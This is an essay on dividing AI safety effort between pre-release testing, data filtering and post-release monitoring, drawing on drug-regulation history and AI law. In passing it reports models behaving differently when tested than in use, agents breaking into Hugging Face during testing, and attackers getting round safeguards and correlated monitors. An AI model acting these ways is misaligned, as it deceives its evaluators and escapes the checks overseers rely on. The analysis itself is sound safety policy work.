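A useful comparison would require the cost of earlier detection and the amount of harm it would prevent, both of which can be roughly estimated for Vioxx. Sertkaya and colleagues put the cost of a phase 3 trial at about $53,000 per patient, so a heart trial with 8,000 participants would have cost about $425 million. If the trial had led to Vioxx's withdrawal a year earlier, it would have prevented at least 16,500 cases of heart disease, at about $26,000 per case.

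That cost looks low only in hindsight, because in 2000 nobody knew which drugs would prove as harmful as Vioxx. If Merck and other companies had run ten such trials on suspect drugs and only one had found a serious harm, the cost would have been about $260,000 per case prevented. Most harmful drugs also have far fewer users than Vioxx had, so the same trial would prevent fewer cases.

Even this rough calculation is impossible for testing before approval. Researchers can count the drugs that companies abandoned over safety, but not the patients those drugs would have injured. Some of the drugs would have reached millions of people and others a few hundred. Doctors might have noticed the harm within weeks, or not for ten years.

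No country has tried the two approaches as substitutes, for example by halving its trials and spending the savings on surveillance. The drugs that Sentinel monitors have already passed through trials, so we can't use its low cost to estimate what it would take to monitor untested ones. Thalidomide is the nearest historical case, since West Germany let it go on sale with little testing. But West Germany had no organised surveillance either, so we can't tell from that disaster how many children good monitoring alone would have saved.

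## Does the drug record apply to AI models?

Drug regulators use both testing and surveillance because each finds harms that the other would miss or find too late. Trials are too small to reveal rare harms, which appear only once many people take a drug. Without trials, regulators would discover common harms only after the public had suffered them. The same argument applies to AI models, because developers can test only a small fraction of the requests that users will later send. The argument doesn't show how much of each a developer needs, and several differences between models and drugs affect the answer.

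### Ten thousand tests without a failure

Suppose a developer gives a model 10,000 test prompts and finds no harmful answers. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. If users have 100 million conversations a day with the model, up to 30,000 a day could include a harmful answer.

Tests are even more likely to miss rarer failures. If one conversation in 10 million goes badly wrong, a test of 10,000 prompts has a 0.1% chance of including a case. With 100 million conversations a day, about ten would go badly wrong, though someone would still have to notice them.

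Developers can afford far more tests than drug companies, which spend about $53,000 per patient in a phase 3 trial. If a prompt costs five cents to run and grade, three million prompts cost $150,000, about as much as three trial patients. If all of them pass, the upper limit on harmful answers falls from 30,000 a day to 100. This is a reason to do more of the safety work before release than the drug record would suggest. However, people can't read three million answers, so software has to grade them, and if it misses half of the harmful ones, the upper limit doubles.

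The rule of three also assumes that the test prompts resemble a random sample of future conversations. Developers often choose unusually difficult prompts, so ordinary users may see fewer failures than the rule allows. But the tests may leave out a whole kind of request. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, give the example of financial institutions' stress tests before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A drug affects the liver in the same way whether or not the patient is in a trial, but Carpenter and Ezell also cite the concern that training may lead a model to behave well in tests and differently in use.

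### Adapting attackers, quick fixes and permanent copies

A drug's side effects do not change when doctors learn to avoid them, but people who misuse AI models look for ways around each new safeguard and share the ones that work. A test against known tricks therefore becomes less informative over time. For a hosted model, this favours filters and monitoring, which the developer can update when attackers change their methods. The maker of an open-weight model can't update copies that people have already downloaded, so it needs a wider safety margin at release to allow for attacks that nobody has invented yet.

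A company that hosts a model can change it within hours, whereas Vioxx stayed on sale for four and a half years after a trial first suggested a risk of heart attacks. Quick correction reduces the harm from late discovery, so a host can leave more to monitoring than a drug company can. But relying on monitoring works only if the company notices the problem and the damage stays small in the meantime. Anthropic could have changed its tests the day after Claude sent the false murder tip, yet the police did not hear about it for 81 days.

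Finding a problem after release helps less with open-weight models than with drugs, because the developer cannot recall downloaded copies. A late warning may still help people at risk protect themselves, for example by fixing a software flaw, but the developer has to put more of its effort into testing and into safeguards inside the model.

Models also change much faster than drugs. A typical drug takes 10 to 15 years to develop, while many models last 10 to 15 months, according to *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay against drug-style approval. In Downing's study of US drugs, the median time to a first safety event was 4.2 years. A developer would have replaced a model at least three times by then, so surveillance that slow would mostly find faults in models that few people still use.

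Evidence about an old model can help assess its successor if the two are similar. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists experience with other released models among the sources for its risk assessments. But Carpenter and Ezell note that evidence about AI is harder to combine than evidence about a drug. Every patient takes the same molecule, while companies fine-tune a model or connect it to other software, and each change can alter the risks. A new version makes evidence from both testing and monitoring less reliable, so these changes do not clearly favour either one. They do favour safeguards that a developer can reuse, such as a filtered dataset or tests built from past incidents.

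### Missing counts and harm to other people

The Sentinel system can compare the number of people who took a drug with the number who fell ill, but AI has no similar system. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the European Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had recorded and where these had affected the EU. For downloaded models, even the developer could not answer those questions. Developers can measure a model's failures in tests much better than its harms in use, which favours testing for now. This is also a reason to fund better counts, because without them nobody can tell whether monitoring works.

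Most drug harms fall on the patients who take the drug, although thalidomide mainly harmed their unborn children. One person who used an AI model to make a weapon could injure thousands of people who had never used the model. Those people would not benefit from the model and could not protect themselves by avoiding it. A low average failure rate gives little protection, because a single failure could be enough for an attack, and reviewers might recognise the misuse only afterwards. Developers therefore need to rely more on safeguards that stop a model from giving dangerous answers, including filters that block them immediately, than on later investigations.

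A drug is also fairly harmless until someone takes it. Carpenter and Ezell point out that a failed drug usually stays on the shelf, whereas someone could steal an unreleased model. Models can also do damage during testing, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2026 that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as they grow more capable. It had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring. So AI developers can't wait until after release to start monitoring, as drug companies mostly can.

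### Data filtering as a kind of drug design

Filtering training data changes the model itself, much as a chemist might alter a molecule to make it less harmful to the liver. Refusal training and other edits to the model are also design changes. A drug trial shows what a drug does without changing it, so the closest AI counterpart is testing a finished model. A deployment filter is a little like a pharmacist who refuses to fill a dangerous prescription.

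The drug record provides little direct evidence about how much to spend on filtering training data. Late trials stopped at least six times as many drugs as surveillance after release later removed, which is evidence for testing before release. But nobody has counted the harms that chemists avoided by never making a dangerous molecule. For data filtering, a developer has to rely on experiments like those in *Deep Ignorance*.

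The drug record suggests that good design doesn't remove the need for testing. Chemists try to design safe drugs, but many still fail in trials. Anthropic likewise had to test trained models to discover that its two-step data filter had failed.

### Releasing a model in stages

Drug companies give a new drug to a few dozen people before giving it to thousands. AI developers can copy this by releasing a model in stages. OpenAI set an early precedent in 2019 when it withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 over fears of misuse (Axios, *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model*, 2026).

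Murati, who was at OpenAI then, now leads Thinking Machines Lab, the developer of an open-weight model called Inkling. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (July 2026) proposes widening access to a model only when the evidence supports doing so. Early stages could include fine-tuning and monitored use on the company's servers, and access for vetted people who defend computer systems. The decision would depend on both the model and how well the rest of society could defend itself. The company might therefore publish a model it had earlier held back, for instance once other companies had fixed the software flaws the model could exploit.

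*Beyond the Binary* (2026) also recommends several levels of openness, chosen according to demonstrated safety and the context of release. It warns that open-weight models catch up with closed ones within a few months. Thinking Machines Lab accepts that the stages have to move quickly, because defenders gain little from practising on an outdated model.

Before publishing Inkling, the company tested it for dangerous knowledge and skills, had four outside organisations look for problems, and fine-tuned it to see how harmful it could become. It concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. Comparing a model with existing ones is reasonable for a single release. But if every developer does this, many small increases in risk could add up to a large one, because each new open model raises the level of risk against which the next is compared.

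The early stages of a release can put a useful upper limit on the failure rate. Suppose 1,000 invited users each have 20 conversations a day for 30 days, and none of the 600,000 conversations goes wrong. The true rate could still be as high as 5 in a million, or 500 failures a day if there are 100 million conversations daily. But that limit is much lower than 10,000 test prompts can give, and it comes from real use.

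However, invited users differ from the public even more than trial patients differ from ordinary patients, because the developer has tried to exclude anyone likely to misuse the model. The early stages are therefore better at revealing accidents, such as a chatbot that flatters people too much, than deliberate misuse. The developer also has no comparison group unless it creates one, perhaps by giving half of the invited users the previous model. If the last stage is publishing the weights, the developer cannot reverse it.

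### Should governments approve models before release?

Under approval regulation, a company must test its product, and a regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead. Carpenter and Ezell explain that this veto makes the testing rules more effective. A company tests more thoroughly because it needs the regulator's consent, and it has reason to stay on good terms with the regulator, which will also judge its next product.

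AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) finds that the FDA's power is greatest before a drug goes on sale and drops significantly afterwards. By contrast, large technology companies can treat fines as an ordinary business expense. The institute also values the FDA's requirement that companies study a drug carefully before they can sell it, because this produces knowledge. The institute's *What Does the FDA Do?* adds that enforcement after a harm depends on agencies with too few resources and often comes too late to repair the damage.

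The AI Now Institute neither endorses nor rejects a new AI agency. It thinks the FDA's methods suit finished applications better than general-purpose models, because nobody can list all the harms a general-purpose model might cause. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) recommends requiring approval for the general-purpose models themselves, since their risks can spread to everything built on them, and a second approval for applications in critical areas. The report drew on interviews with 20 experts and mainly compared AI with medical devices. It would also require companies to disclose incidents and near misses after release, and to restrict or retire models that prove harmful.

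The better view depends on the harm. A regulator can test a hospital's diagnostic tool on the kinds of patients it will serve, and the general-purpose model underneath may matter less than how the hospital uses it. *FDA Perspective on the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* argues that repeated monitoring where such tools are used should be central. But a person who wants instructions for a weapon can ask the general-purpose model directly. Approval of the model itself therefore makes most sense for a short list of extreme dangers.

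Even for these, Carpenter and Ezell doubt that the conditions for approval exist yet. Regulators know how to define and measure liver damage from a drug, but have no established indicators that a model could cause a catastrophe. They may not know which modified models count as new products, or find out about a model that a small or foreign laboratory trains in secret. Companies that rent out computing power could report very large training runs, but not small modifications.

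Checking the companies' work would also take many people. Carpenter and Ezell note that US agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. The EU's unit for evaluating AI models had 36 staff when its new powers were about to begin (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

Drug-style approval could also be too slow for AI models. The FDA usually aims to review a drug in ten months, which is two thirds or more of the life of a model that lasts 10 to 15 months. This is a good reason not to copy the FDA's timetable, but a weaker objection to approval itself, because much of the time spent on a drug goes into treating and following patients, while many AI tests can run in parallel on computers.

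The US government already influences some releases informally. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, complained in July about the evaluation process the White House had set up by executive order. Anthropic's Claude Fable had been unavailable for weeks over safety concerns, and OpenAI had delayed a model, reportedly at the White House's request. Cato objected that outsiders didn't know what had made the models too dangerous or what would make them safe enough. This is a strong objection to secret standards, and publishing the standards would answer much of it.

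Drug regulation developed gradually. The US drug law of 1906 let the government inspect medicines and remove them from the market, but not veto them before sale. Review before sale came only in the 1930s. AI regulators could likewise start by collecting test results and incident reports, and add a veto once they know what to measure. Carpenter and Ezell warn that under this approach, the worst AI harms might leave no chance to learn from them.

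### Legal duties before and after release

The EU's AI Act lets companies release general-purpose models without asking permission. Providers of models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable ones, have to test them and reduce serious risks both before and after release. They also have to report serious incidents after release. Mätzler explains in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that these providers can follow the EU's code of practice or show that they comply in another way.

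These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. According to 高 (2026), in the Chinese news report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, the Commission can now demand documents, evaluate a model, order changes and have a model taken off the market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, it can evaluate models even before release. The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August.

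In practice the EU still depends heavily on what companies choose to tell it. A member of the European Parliament who helped write the Act complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post. Uuk describes an open letter in which researchers and campaigners urged the EU to build the capacity to check companies' claims, because the Act's most demanding duties rest on the companies' own declarations. Separate rules for high-risk uses, such as scoring exams or sorting job applications, will not apply until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

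California's SB 53, passed in 2025, also gives no agency a veto. Developers design their own safety practices but must publish them along with evidence, and the law gives the state ways to check. After release, developers must report serious incidents. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) presents the law as a way to gather evidence for later rules, and says California still needs to improve its capacity to evaluate models. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's.

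Proposals in the US Congress go much further in regulating models before release. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared three of them on 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Who would test models | Other main powers or duties |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies, before internal or public use | Binding safety standards, limits on how fast capabilities grow, liability for harm to third parties |
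| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Government approval before each advanced model's release |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, is the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties. They published an outline on 19 November, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, which is longer than many models last, but the government could order emergency halts almost at once.

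None of the three would override stronger state laws. This is a recent change. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June that an early version of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden state AI laws for three years. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that a Senate draft in September would also have overridden them. Congress has passed none of these proposals, and sponsors will have to reintroduce unfinished bills after its term ends in early January. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has told leading developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December.

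### Rules in advance or liability afterwards

Governments can also rely on lawsuits, which give companies a reason to prevent harm by making them pay for it afterward. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, the economist Steven Shavell (1984) set out four conditions that determine whether lawsuits work better than rules set in advance.

Liability works better than regulation when a company understands its risks better than the regulator does, because the regulator might require the wrong precautions. It also tends to cost less to administer, since courts act only when someone has been harmed, while a regulator has to check every company.

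Rules work better than the threat of a lawsuit when a company could not pay for all the harm it might cause. A company worth $1 billion can lose no more in a $100 billion disaster than in a $1 billion one, so the threat gives it too little reason to prevent the larger disaster. Rules also work better when the company would probably escape a lawsuit because the harm is spread over many people, takes years to appear or is hard to trace to its cause.

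The Vioxx case shows that the threat of lawsuits can be weak even against a rich company. Merck's settlements fell far short of what patients lost, and most patients could not have proved that the drug caused their heart attacks. AI cases raise similar problems. The AI Now Institute describes proof of causation as a significant barrier, and a victim may not know which model an attacker used.

Shavell's conditions support different approaches for different AI harms. The possible damage from AI help with weapons exceeds what any developer could pay, which strongly favours setting rules in advance. But developers know more about their models than regulators do, so a rule that requires a certain level of safety may work better than one that prescribes a particular filter.

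Liability can play a larger role when a hosted chatbot harms its user, because the victim is known, the company may have kept the conversations, and a large company can usually afford the damages. Some lawmakers want to make such claims easier, and Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House draft from October with that aim.

Liability is weakest for open-weight models. One person may remove the safeguards, another may publish the altered copy and a third may misuse it, and the victim may not be able to identify any of them. A court might also hesitate to blame the maker for changes that other people made. Governments that want makers to take this risk into account will probably have to set rules that apply before the weights are published.

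## How should a limited safety budget be divided?

GovAI's August 2026 survey describes five practices that developers use against extreme misuse, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Data filtering and post-training techniques change the model itself, while monitoring and access limits apply when it is in use. The fifth practice, testing before release, helps a developer decide whether to release a model, on what conditions and with which safeguards. A developer who does all five still has to decide where to spend the next million dollars. A simple quantitative model can help, even though most of the numbers in it are guesses.

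### The harm that remains

Let A be the number of harmful attempts in a year and L the average loss when one succeeds. Each layer has a pass rate, p. With three layers, the expected harm is

A × p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × L

Here p₂ counts only attempts that have already got through the first layer, and p₃ only those that have got through both.

Suppose people make 10,000 harmful attempts a year on a hosted chatbot. Refusal training lets through 20% of them, a deployment filter lets through 10% of those, and monitoring stops half of the rest before they do damage. The remaining 100 succeed. If each causes a loss of $100,000, the yearly harm is $10 million.

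Halving any one of the three pass rates would avert $5 million, however strong that layer already is, so the developer should compare the cost of halving each one. For example, a better filter might cost $1 million a year and refuse another 2 million harmless requests. If each refusal costs the user 50 cents in lost time, over-blocking adds $1 million, and the filter is still well worth the total of $2 million.

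Adding enough reviewers to halve the pass rate of monitoring costs $4 million. That would also have been worth buying by itself, but once the better filter is running, only $5 million of harm remains. The extra reviewers would avert $2.5 million of it, which is less than they cost. The developer therefore has to redo the calculation after each purchase.

A rough estimate of the average loss is good enough if every plausible value leads to the same decision. The better filter prevents 50 successes a year for $2 million, so it pays for itself if the average loss is above $40,000. A developer who thinks the loss is between $60,000 and $1 million doesn't need a better estimate, but one who thinks it might be as low as $10,000 should first spend some money on getting one.

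Attackers who fail usually try again, but the model doesn't show this because it counts attempts instead of people. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), in its second key update, reported that sophisticated attackers could get past safeguards about half the time when they had 10 attempts. If the attempts were independent, each had about a 7% chance of success. A filter that halved that chance would lower an attacker's overall chance from 50% to 29%. Closing the account after three attempts would lower it to 19% without changing the filter, if the attacker couldn't open another account.

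The average loss is hardest to estimate for weapons, where most successes might lead to nothing and one might kill thousands. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that AI companies should treat conventional terrorist attacks as about as important as attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and hire experts in terrorism. In the model, 1,000 successes that cost $1 million each count as much as one that costs $1 billion. Equal spending would make sense if conventional attacks were frequent enough to make up for their smaller size, and if the AI's help made a real difference to them, which it may not for simple attacks that need little help to plan.

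### Do two safeguards multiply?

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". The usual assumption is that layers fail independently, which would let a developer measure each layer's pass rate separately and multiply the rates.

The image experiment by Friedrich and colleagues offers a rough test of this. Cleaning the training data alone lowered the rate of unsafe pictures from 20.6% to 16.6%, which is 81% of the original rate. The safer text encoder alone lowered it to 13.0%, or 63%. If the two effects multiply, using both should give

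20.6% × 0.81 × 0.63 ≈ 10.5%

The observed rate was 9.6%, slightly better than predicted. A second check uses ordinary CLIP, the encoder without safety training. Its rate with uncleaned data was 18.5%. Multiplying gives a predicted rate of 14.9% with cleaned data, and the observed rate was 14.7%.

Multiplying predicts the results well, but so does subtraction, which gives 9.0% for the first case. The observed rate lies between the two predictions, so the experiment doesn't show which rule is better. The figures show no sign that the two safeguards overlap much, which is plausible because one affects what the model has seen and the other affects how it reads a request.

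Safeguards that work in similar ways are more likely to share a weakness. Suppose two filters each let through 10% of harmful requests. If they fail independently, 1% get through both. If the second filter misses half of what the first one missed, 5% get through. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) points out that correlation shrinks the gain from a second layer without removing it. In this example, the second filter still halves the number of harmful requests that get through, but a developer who assumed the filters were independent would have expected a tenfold reduction.

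The general formula for the share that gets through both is

p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where r is the correlation between the two layers' failures. In the example, a correlation of 0.44 is enough to raise the share from 1% to 5%.

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured almost exactly this difference. The experiment used descriptions of actions an AI agent might take on a computer, including 560 that a safeguard should block. Some of the checks were language models acting as judges, and another was a list of 174 fixed rules for detecting dangerous patterns in the text of the action.

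| Pair of checks | Missed by each alone | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The rules were less accurate than a second judge, but adding them to the first judge helped far more. Yang also found that a safeguard can improve without making the system safer. Extra rules about cloud computing cut the rule list's misses by a fifth, but three judges combined with the original rules would have stopped all of the newly caught actions anyway. A team that rewards each layer's staff for that layer's score could easily fund improvements like this.

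Nobody in Yang's experiment was trying to get past the checks. A determined attacker would look for actions that every check misses, so the figures in practice could be much worse.

Shared weaknesses are an old problem in engineering. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which Knight and Leveson had people independently write programs to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would allow, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the difficult parts of a problem. More recently, Nogueira and colleagues tested code written by twelve AI models for 224 problems. Combining five programs by majority vote improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently.

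Estimated pass rates make the problem worse. *CivicShield* (2026), a proposed design for government chatbots, estimates from earlier research that four of its layers would let through 30%, 15%, 20% and 5% of a certain kind of attack. Multiplying these rates gives an overall pass rate of 0.045%. The paper warns that three of the layers might fail together because they all rely on understanding the meaning of a conversation. In the worst case, every attack that got past the best layer would also get past the other three, and 5% of attacks would succeed, more than 100 times the first estimate.

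Developers can avoid much of this guesswork by testing a new layer on the attempts that got through the existing ones. This measures the pass rate needed for the model and takes fewer tests than finding every layer's failures from scratch. If the existing layers are strong, however, too few attempts may get through to learn from.

### One-off costs, running costs and retraining

A developer pays for data filtering once per training run and for a deployment filter on every request. In *Deep Ignorance*, filtering took 0.83% as much computing as training. The same share of a $100 million training run would be $830,000. A deployment filter that adds 1% to the cost of running the model also costs $830,000 once the model has had $83 million of use:

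0.83% × $100 million = 1% × $83 million

The deployment filter is cheaper below the break-even level of use, and the data filter is cheaper above it. That level depends heavily on the deployment filter's overhead. At the 23.7% overhead that Anthropic measured for its 2025 filters, it would be only $3.5 million of use.

These sums are only illustrative and leave out staff time. Two safeguards that cost the same may also prevent different amounts of harm, so the break-even point matters only if both would be adequate.

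*The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) compares how easily a government or company could misuse safety methods to suppress information. It rates the computing needed to change what a model learns in pre-training as very high, and the computing needed for run-time controls as negligible to moderate. Data filtering looks much more demanding here than the 0.83% suggests because the paper includes the computing needed to retrain the model. A developer who is about to train a model anyway needs extra computing only for the filter, while one who wants to change the data of a finished model needs a new training run.

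That makes late discoveries costly. If testers find after a $100 million run that the data filter missed an important subject, removing it from the data means spending up to another $100 million. A 1% chance of a full retraining adds $1 million to the expected cost, more than the filtering itself costs. Careful filtering at the start pays for itself if it lowers that chance by 0.83 percentage points. An overly broad filter can also lead to retraining, if customers discover that the model lacks biology knowledge they need.

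The host of a closed model would rarely retrain it just to fix a data problem found after release. It would add a rule to the deployment filter and correct the data before training the next model. For the maker of an open-weight model, the main problem with a late discovery is the harm that copies already downloaded can still do.

### Four products

The table applies this reasoning to four products. The percentages are rough judgements, since nobody knows the number of attempts, the pass rates and the losses well enough to calculate them. They apply to the money left after the developer has met its legal duties, such as checking image data for known child sexual abuse material.

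| Product and harm | Data filtering | Later training and edits | Testing and release decisions | Filters, permissions and access limits | Monitoring and response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model, biological weapons | 35% | 15% | 40% | 0% | 10% |
| Hosted chatbot, self-harm | 5% | 35% | 15% | 15% | 30% |
| Hosted image generator, sexual and violent pictures | 20% | 15% | 10% | 40% | 15% |
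| Hosted coding agent, hacking and unauthorised actions | 5% | 15% | 15% | 40% | 25% |

For **an open-weight model with biology knowledge**, the money has to go into work that the developer finishes before release. An attacker who has downloaded the model can leave out the deployment filter, so the filter's pass rate is 100% however much it cost. Running a data filter is cheap, so most of the 35% would pay for biologists to decide what to remove and to check that the model still knows enough harmless biology. Edits get a smaller share because fine-tuning can undo them.

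Testing gets the largest share because publishing the weights is irreversible. Testers should fine-tune the model as an attacker would and record how much it costs to restore the missing knowledge. If it costs a few hundred dollars, the developer can still decide to keep the model on its own servers. The 10% for monitoring would pay for finding altered copies on hosting sites and collecting reports that could improve the next model.

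This split assumes that attackers would find it hard to assemble the material that the filter removed. If someone published a good collection of it, the filter would prevent little harm. The developer should then move most of the training-data budget into hosted access for vetted researchers, and stop publishing the weights of models that would be dangerous with the knowledge restored.

**A hosted chatbot and self-harm.** Data filtering has done little to improve how models behave towards people, so it gets only 5% of the budget. Later training matters much more, and developers should aim it at long conversations. *AI Safety at the Frontier* describes research on an "Assistant Axis" in language models' internal activity. Models drift along this axis during emotionally charged conversations, and harmful replies become more common as they do. Tests that use only single messages would miss this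 drift.

Blocking too much can itself be dangerous here, because a person in distress may take a refusal badly, so it is better for a filter to trigger a more careful reply than to end the conversation. The right threshold also depends on what happens after a flag. Wrongly flagging 100 people does little harm if they are only shown a helpline number, but serious harm if the police are sent to their homes.

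Monitoring gets 30% because the warning signs may build up over weeks. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) argues that monitoring mainly detects problems and passes them on, and that its value depends on whether the alerts lead to timely action. The split assumes they do. If the company has nobody who can respond within hours, monitoring mostly produces evidence for a later lawsuit. In that case, the company should spend the money on training and testing before release, and keep children off the service.

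Suppose a hosted image generator has a filter on finished pictures that catches 90% of the unsafe ones. The filter would lower the rate of unsafe pictures in the image experiment from 20.6% to about 2%. Adding clean data and the safer encoder would lower it to about 1%, if the filter still caught 90% of the remaining unsafe pictures. The filter accounts for most of the reduction, so it gets the largest share of the budget.

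Data cleaning is still worth funding because it is cheap. Friedrich's team used about 370 GPU-hours to label 7.94 million pictures. At that speed and $4 an hour, labelling a billion pictures would cost around $190,000. The team advises developers to divide their effort in a similar way, by cleaning the data, choosing a safer encoder, and putting the remaining safety budget into defences against adversarial requests.

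The training-data budget should go mainly to nudity and sexual content, which respond best to cleaning. Friedrich and colleagues found that across models released since 2022, the rate of nudity stayed flat while that of self-harm pictures rose. They suggest that developers may have filtered sexual content and left other kinds mostly alone. Since cleaning hardly affected self-harm pictures in their experiment, a filter on requests and outputs looks like the better way to address the rise.

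This split assumes the company keeps the model on its own servers. If it publishes the weights, users can remove the filter, and most of that 40% should move to the data and the encoder. The company should also repeat its tests after any fine-tuning, because fine-tuning reduced the benefit of clean data in the experiment.

A hosted coding agent could help a criminal break into a network, or damage one without anyone asking it to. Moonshot's cuts to the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro lowered the model's score on a hacking test by only nine and a half points, and deeper cuts would probably make a coding agent worse at its job. Most of the budget should instead go to limiting what the agent can do, for instance by blocking it from live databases and requiring a person to approve risky commands.

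The checks on an AI system's actions should differ from each other. At the rates Yang measured, a rule list and a judge would together miss about 130 of 10,000 dangerous actions, while two judges would miss about 520. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* warns against using one AI model to write software, defend it and test it, because the three roles then have the same blind spots. Rules also fail badly in situations their authors didn't have in mind, and the rule list missed more than half of a set of actions from areas it did not target. That is one reason to spend a quarter of the budget on monitoring whole sequences of actions.

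Data controls get a small share on the assumption that nobody can separate hacking from ordinary programming. If removable modules or token-level filtering could separate them in a large model, data controls would deserve a far larger share, especially because they would still protect people if someone stole the weights.

### Data first, deployment first, or defences outside the model

People who want developers to prioritise training-data controls argue that a model can't easily reveal what it never learned, and that this protection remains after release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes work on pre-training data as a potentially powerful way to control both what models can do and how they tend to behave. Removing toxic text has not improved behaviour much, but adding text may help. *AI Safety at the Frontier* reports an experiment in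 which extra training on artificial documents about well-behaved AI cut misaligned behaviour from 45% to 9%. A developer could therefore spend part of its data budget on writing documents as well as removing them.

The main argument for prioritizing controls after release is flexibility. *No Retroactive Cure for Infringement during Training* (2026) says that run-time controls have become the dominant standard in commercial AI because they are relatively cheap and developers can update them quickly without retraining. A developer doesn't have to predict every misuse in advance, and can undo a mistake the same day. But what the model learned stays in its weights, where someone who steals them or gets around the controls can reach it. The paper, which is about copyright, also argues that later filters do not cure an infringement that happened during training. The same is true of other wrongs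 in the training data itself, such as copies of abuse images.

The two camps often have different products in mind. The case for funding deployment safeguards first is strong for a hosted model that the developer updates every few months, where flexibility matters a lot, but weak for a model whose weights the developer plans to release. Companies that host a model now and release its weights later should fund the data work from the start, because they can't add it at the end.

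Other proposals would put more money into controlling who can use a model's dangerous abilities. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) argues that filters usually judge a user's purpose from the text of the request, which an attacker can fake. It proposes sorting a model's output into risk categories and checking whether the user has the verification each category requires, such as an affiliation with a research institution. A verified vaccine researcher could then get answers that are withheld from the public.

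In the model, access limits reduce both the number of attempts and the harm from over-blocking, which a stricter filter cannot do. They suit weapons and hacking, where legitimate users are fairly few and often have employers who can vouch for them. They would do little about self-harm, where the person at risk is an ordinary user. Independent researchers and people in poorer countries may also find it hard to prove who they are. And access limits on one company's model achieve less if an open-weight model can do the same thing.

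People who want society to strengthen its own defences start from that last problem. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They favour a broad range of defences, with model alignment as only one part, and call resilience the most neglected part today. Better defences reduce the loss from every successful attack, whichever model the attacker used and whether or not its safeguards worked.

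Some version of this view has broad support. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) recommends measures across society to complement safeguards in the models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that network defenders have a brief advantage and should use AI to find and fix weaknesses before hacking ability becomes widespread. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, warn that American critical infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone can guard against the risks. If so, the loss per successful attack may be rising while developers work on the pass rates.

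A company has too little reason to pay for such defences. Suppose its models account for a tenth of all AI-assisted attacks. If it spends $1 million on defences that avert $5 million of harm, only $500,000 of that harm would have come from its own models, so a company that counts only its own share would not spend the money. Governments should therefore fund most of this work. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* also looks beyond developers to how mistakes by distributors and governments could contribute to an attack.

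Resilience is also slow to build and covers some harms better than others. A software company can issue a fix within days, though many users will install it late. Preparing hospitals for a new disease takes years, and no public defence can take back a sexual fake that thousands of people have seen. Kapoor and colleagues make a good case for spending more on resilience than society does now. But resilience can't replace safeguards in the model while those defences are missing, so a developer who releases a dangerous model has to plan around the defences that exist at the time.

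### Using incidents to improve the next training run

Monitoring can be worth more than the harm it prevents directly, because developers can use it to decide what to filter next. Suppose reviewers notice that people are getting useful answers about a laboratory technique that the data filter wasn't meant to cover. The developer can add a rule to the deployment filter that day, then search the training data for documents on the technique, ask specialists which of them matter, and remove those before the next training run. If the company already planned to train a new model, correcting the data costs only some extra labelling, whereas retraining immediately could cost $100 million.

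When a model gives a bad answer, reviewers can't see which of several hundred million training documents made it possible. The *Singapore Consensus* describes methods that trace a model's behaviour to particular training examples, and suggests that they could help developers choose safer data. Without these methods, developers can search the documents by topic, but that can miss the real cause, and no single document is responsible when the model has combined harmless material into something harmful.

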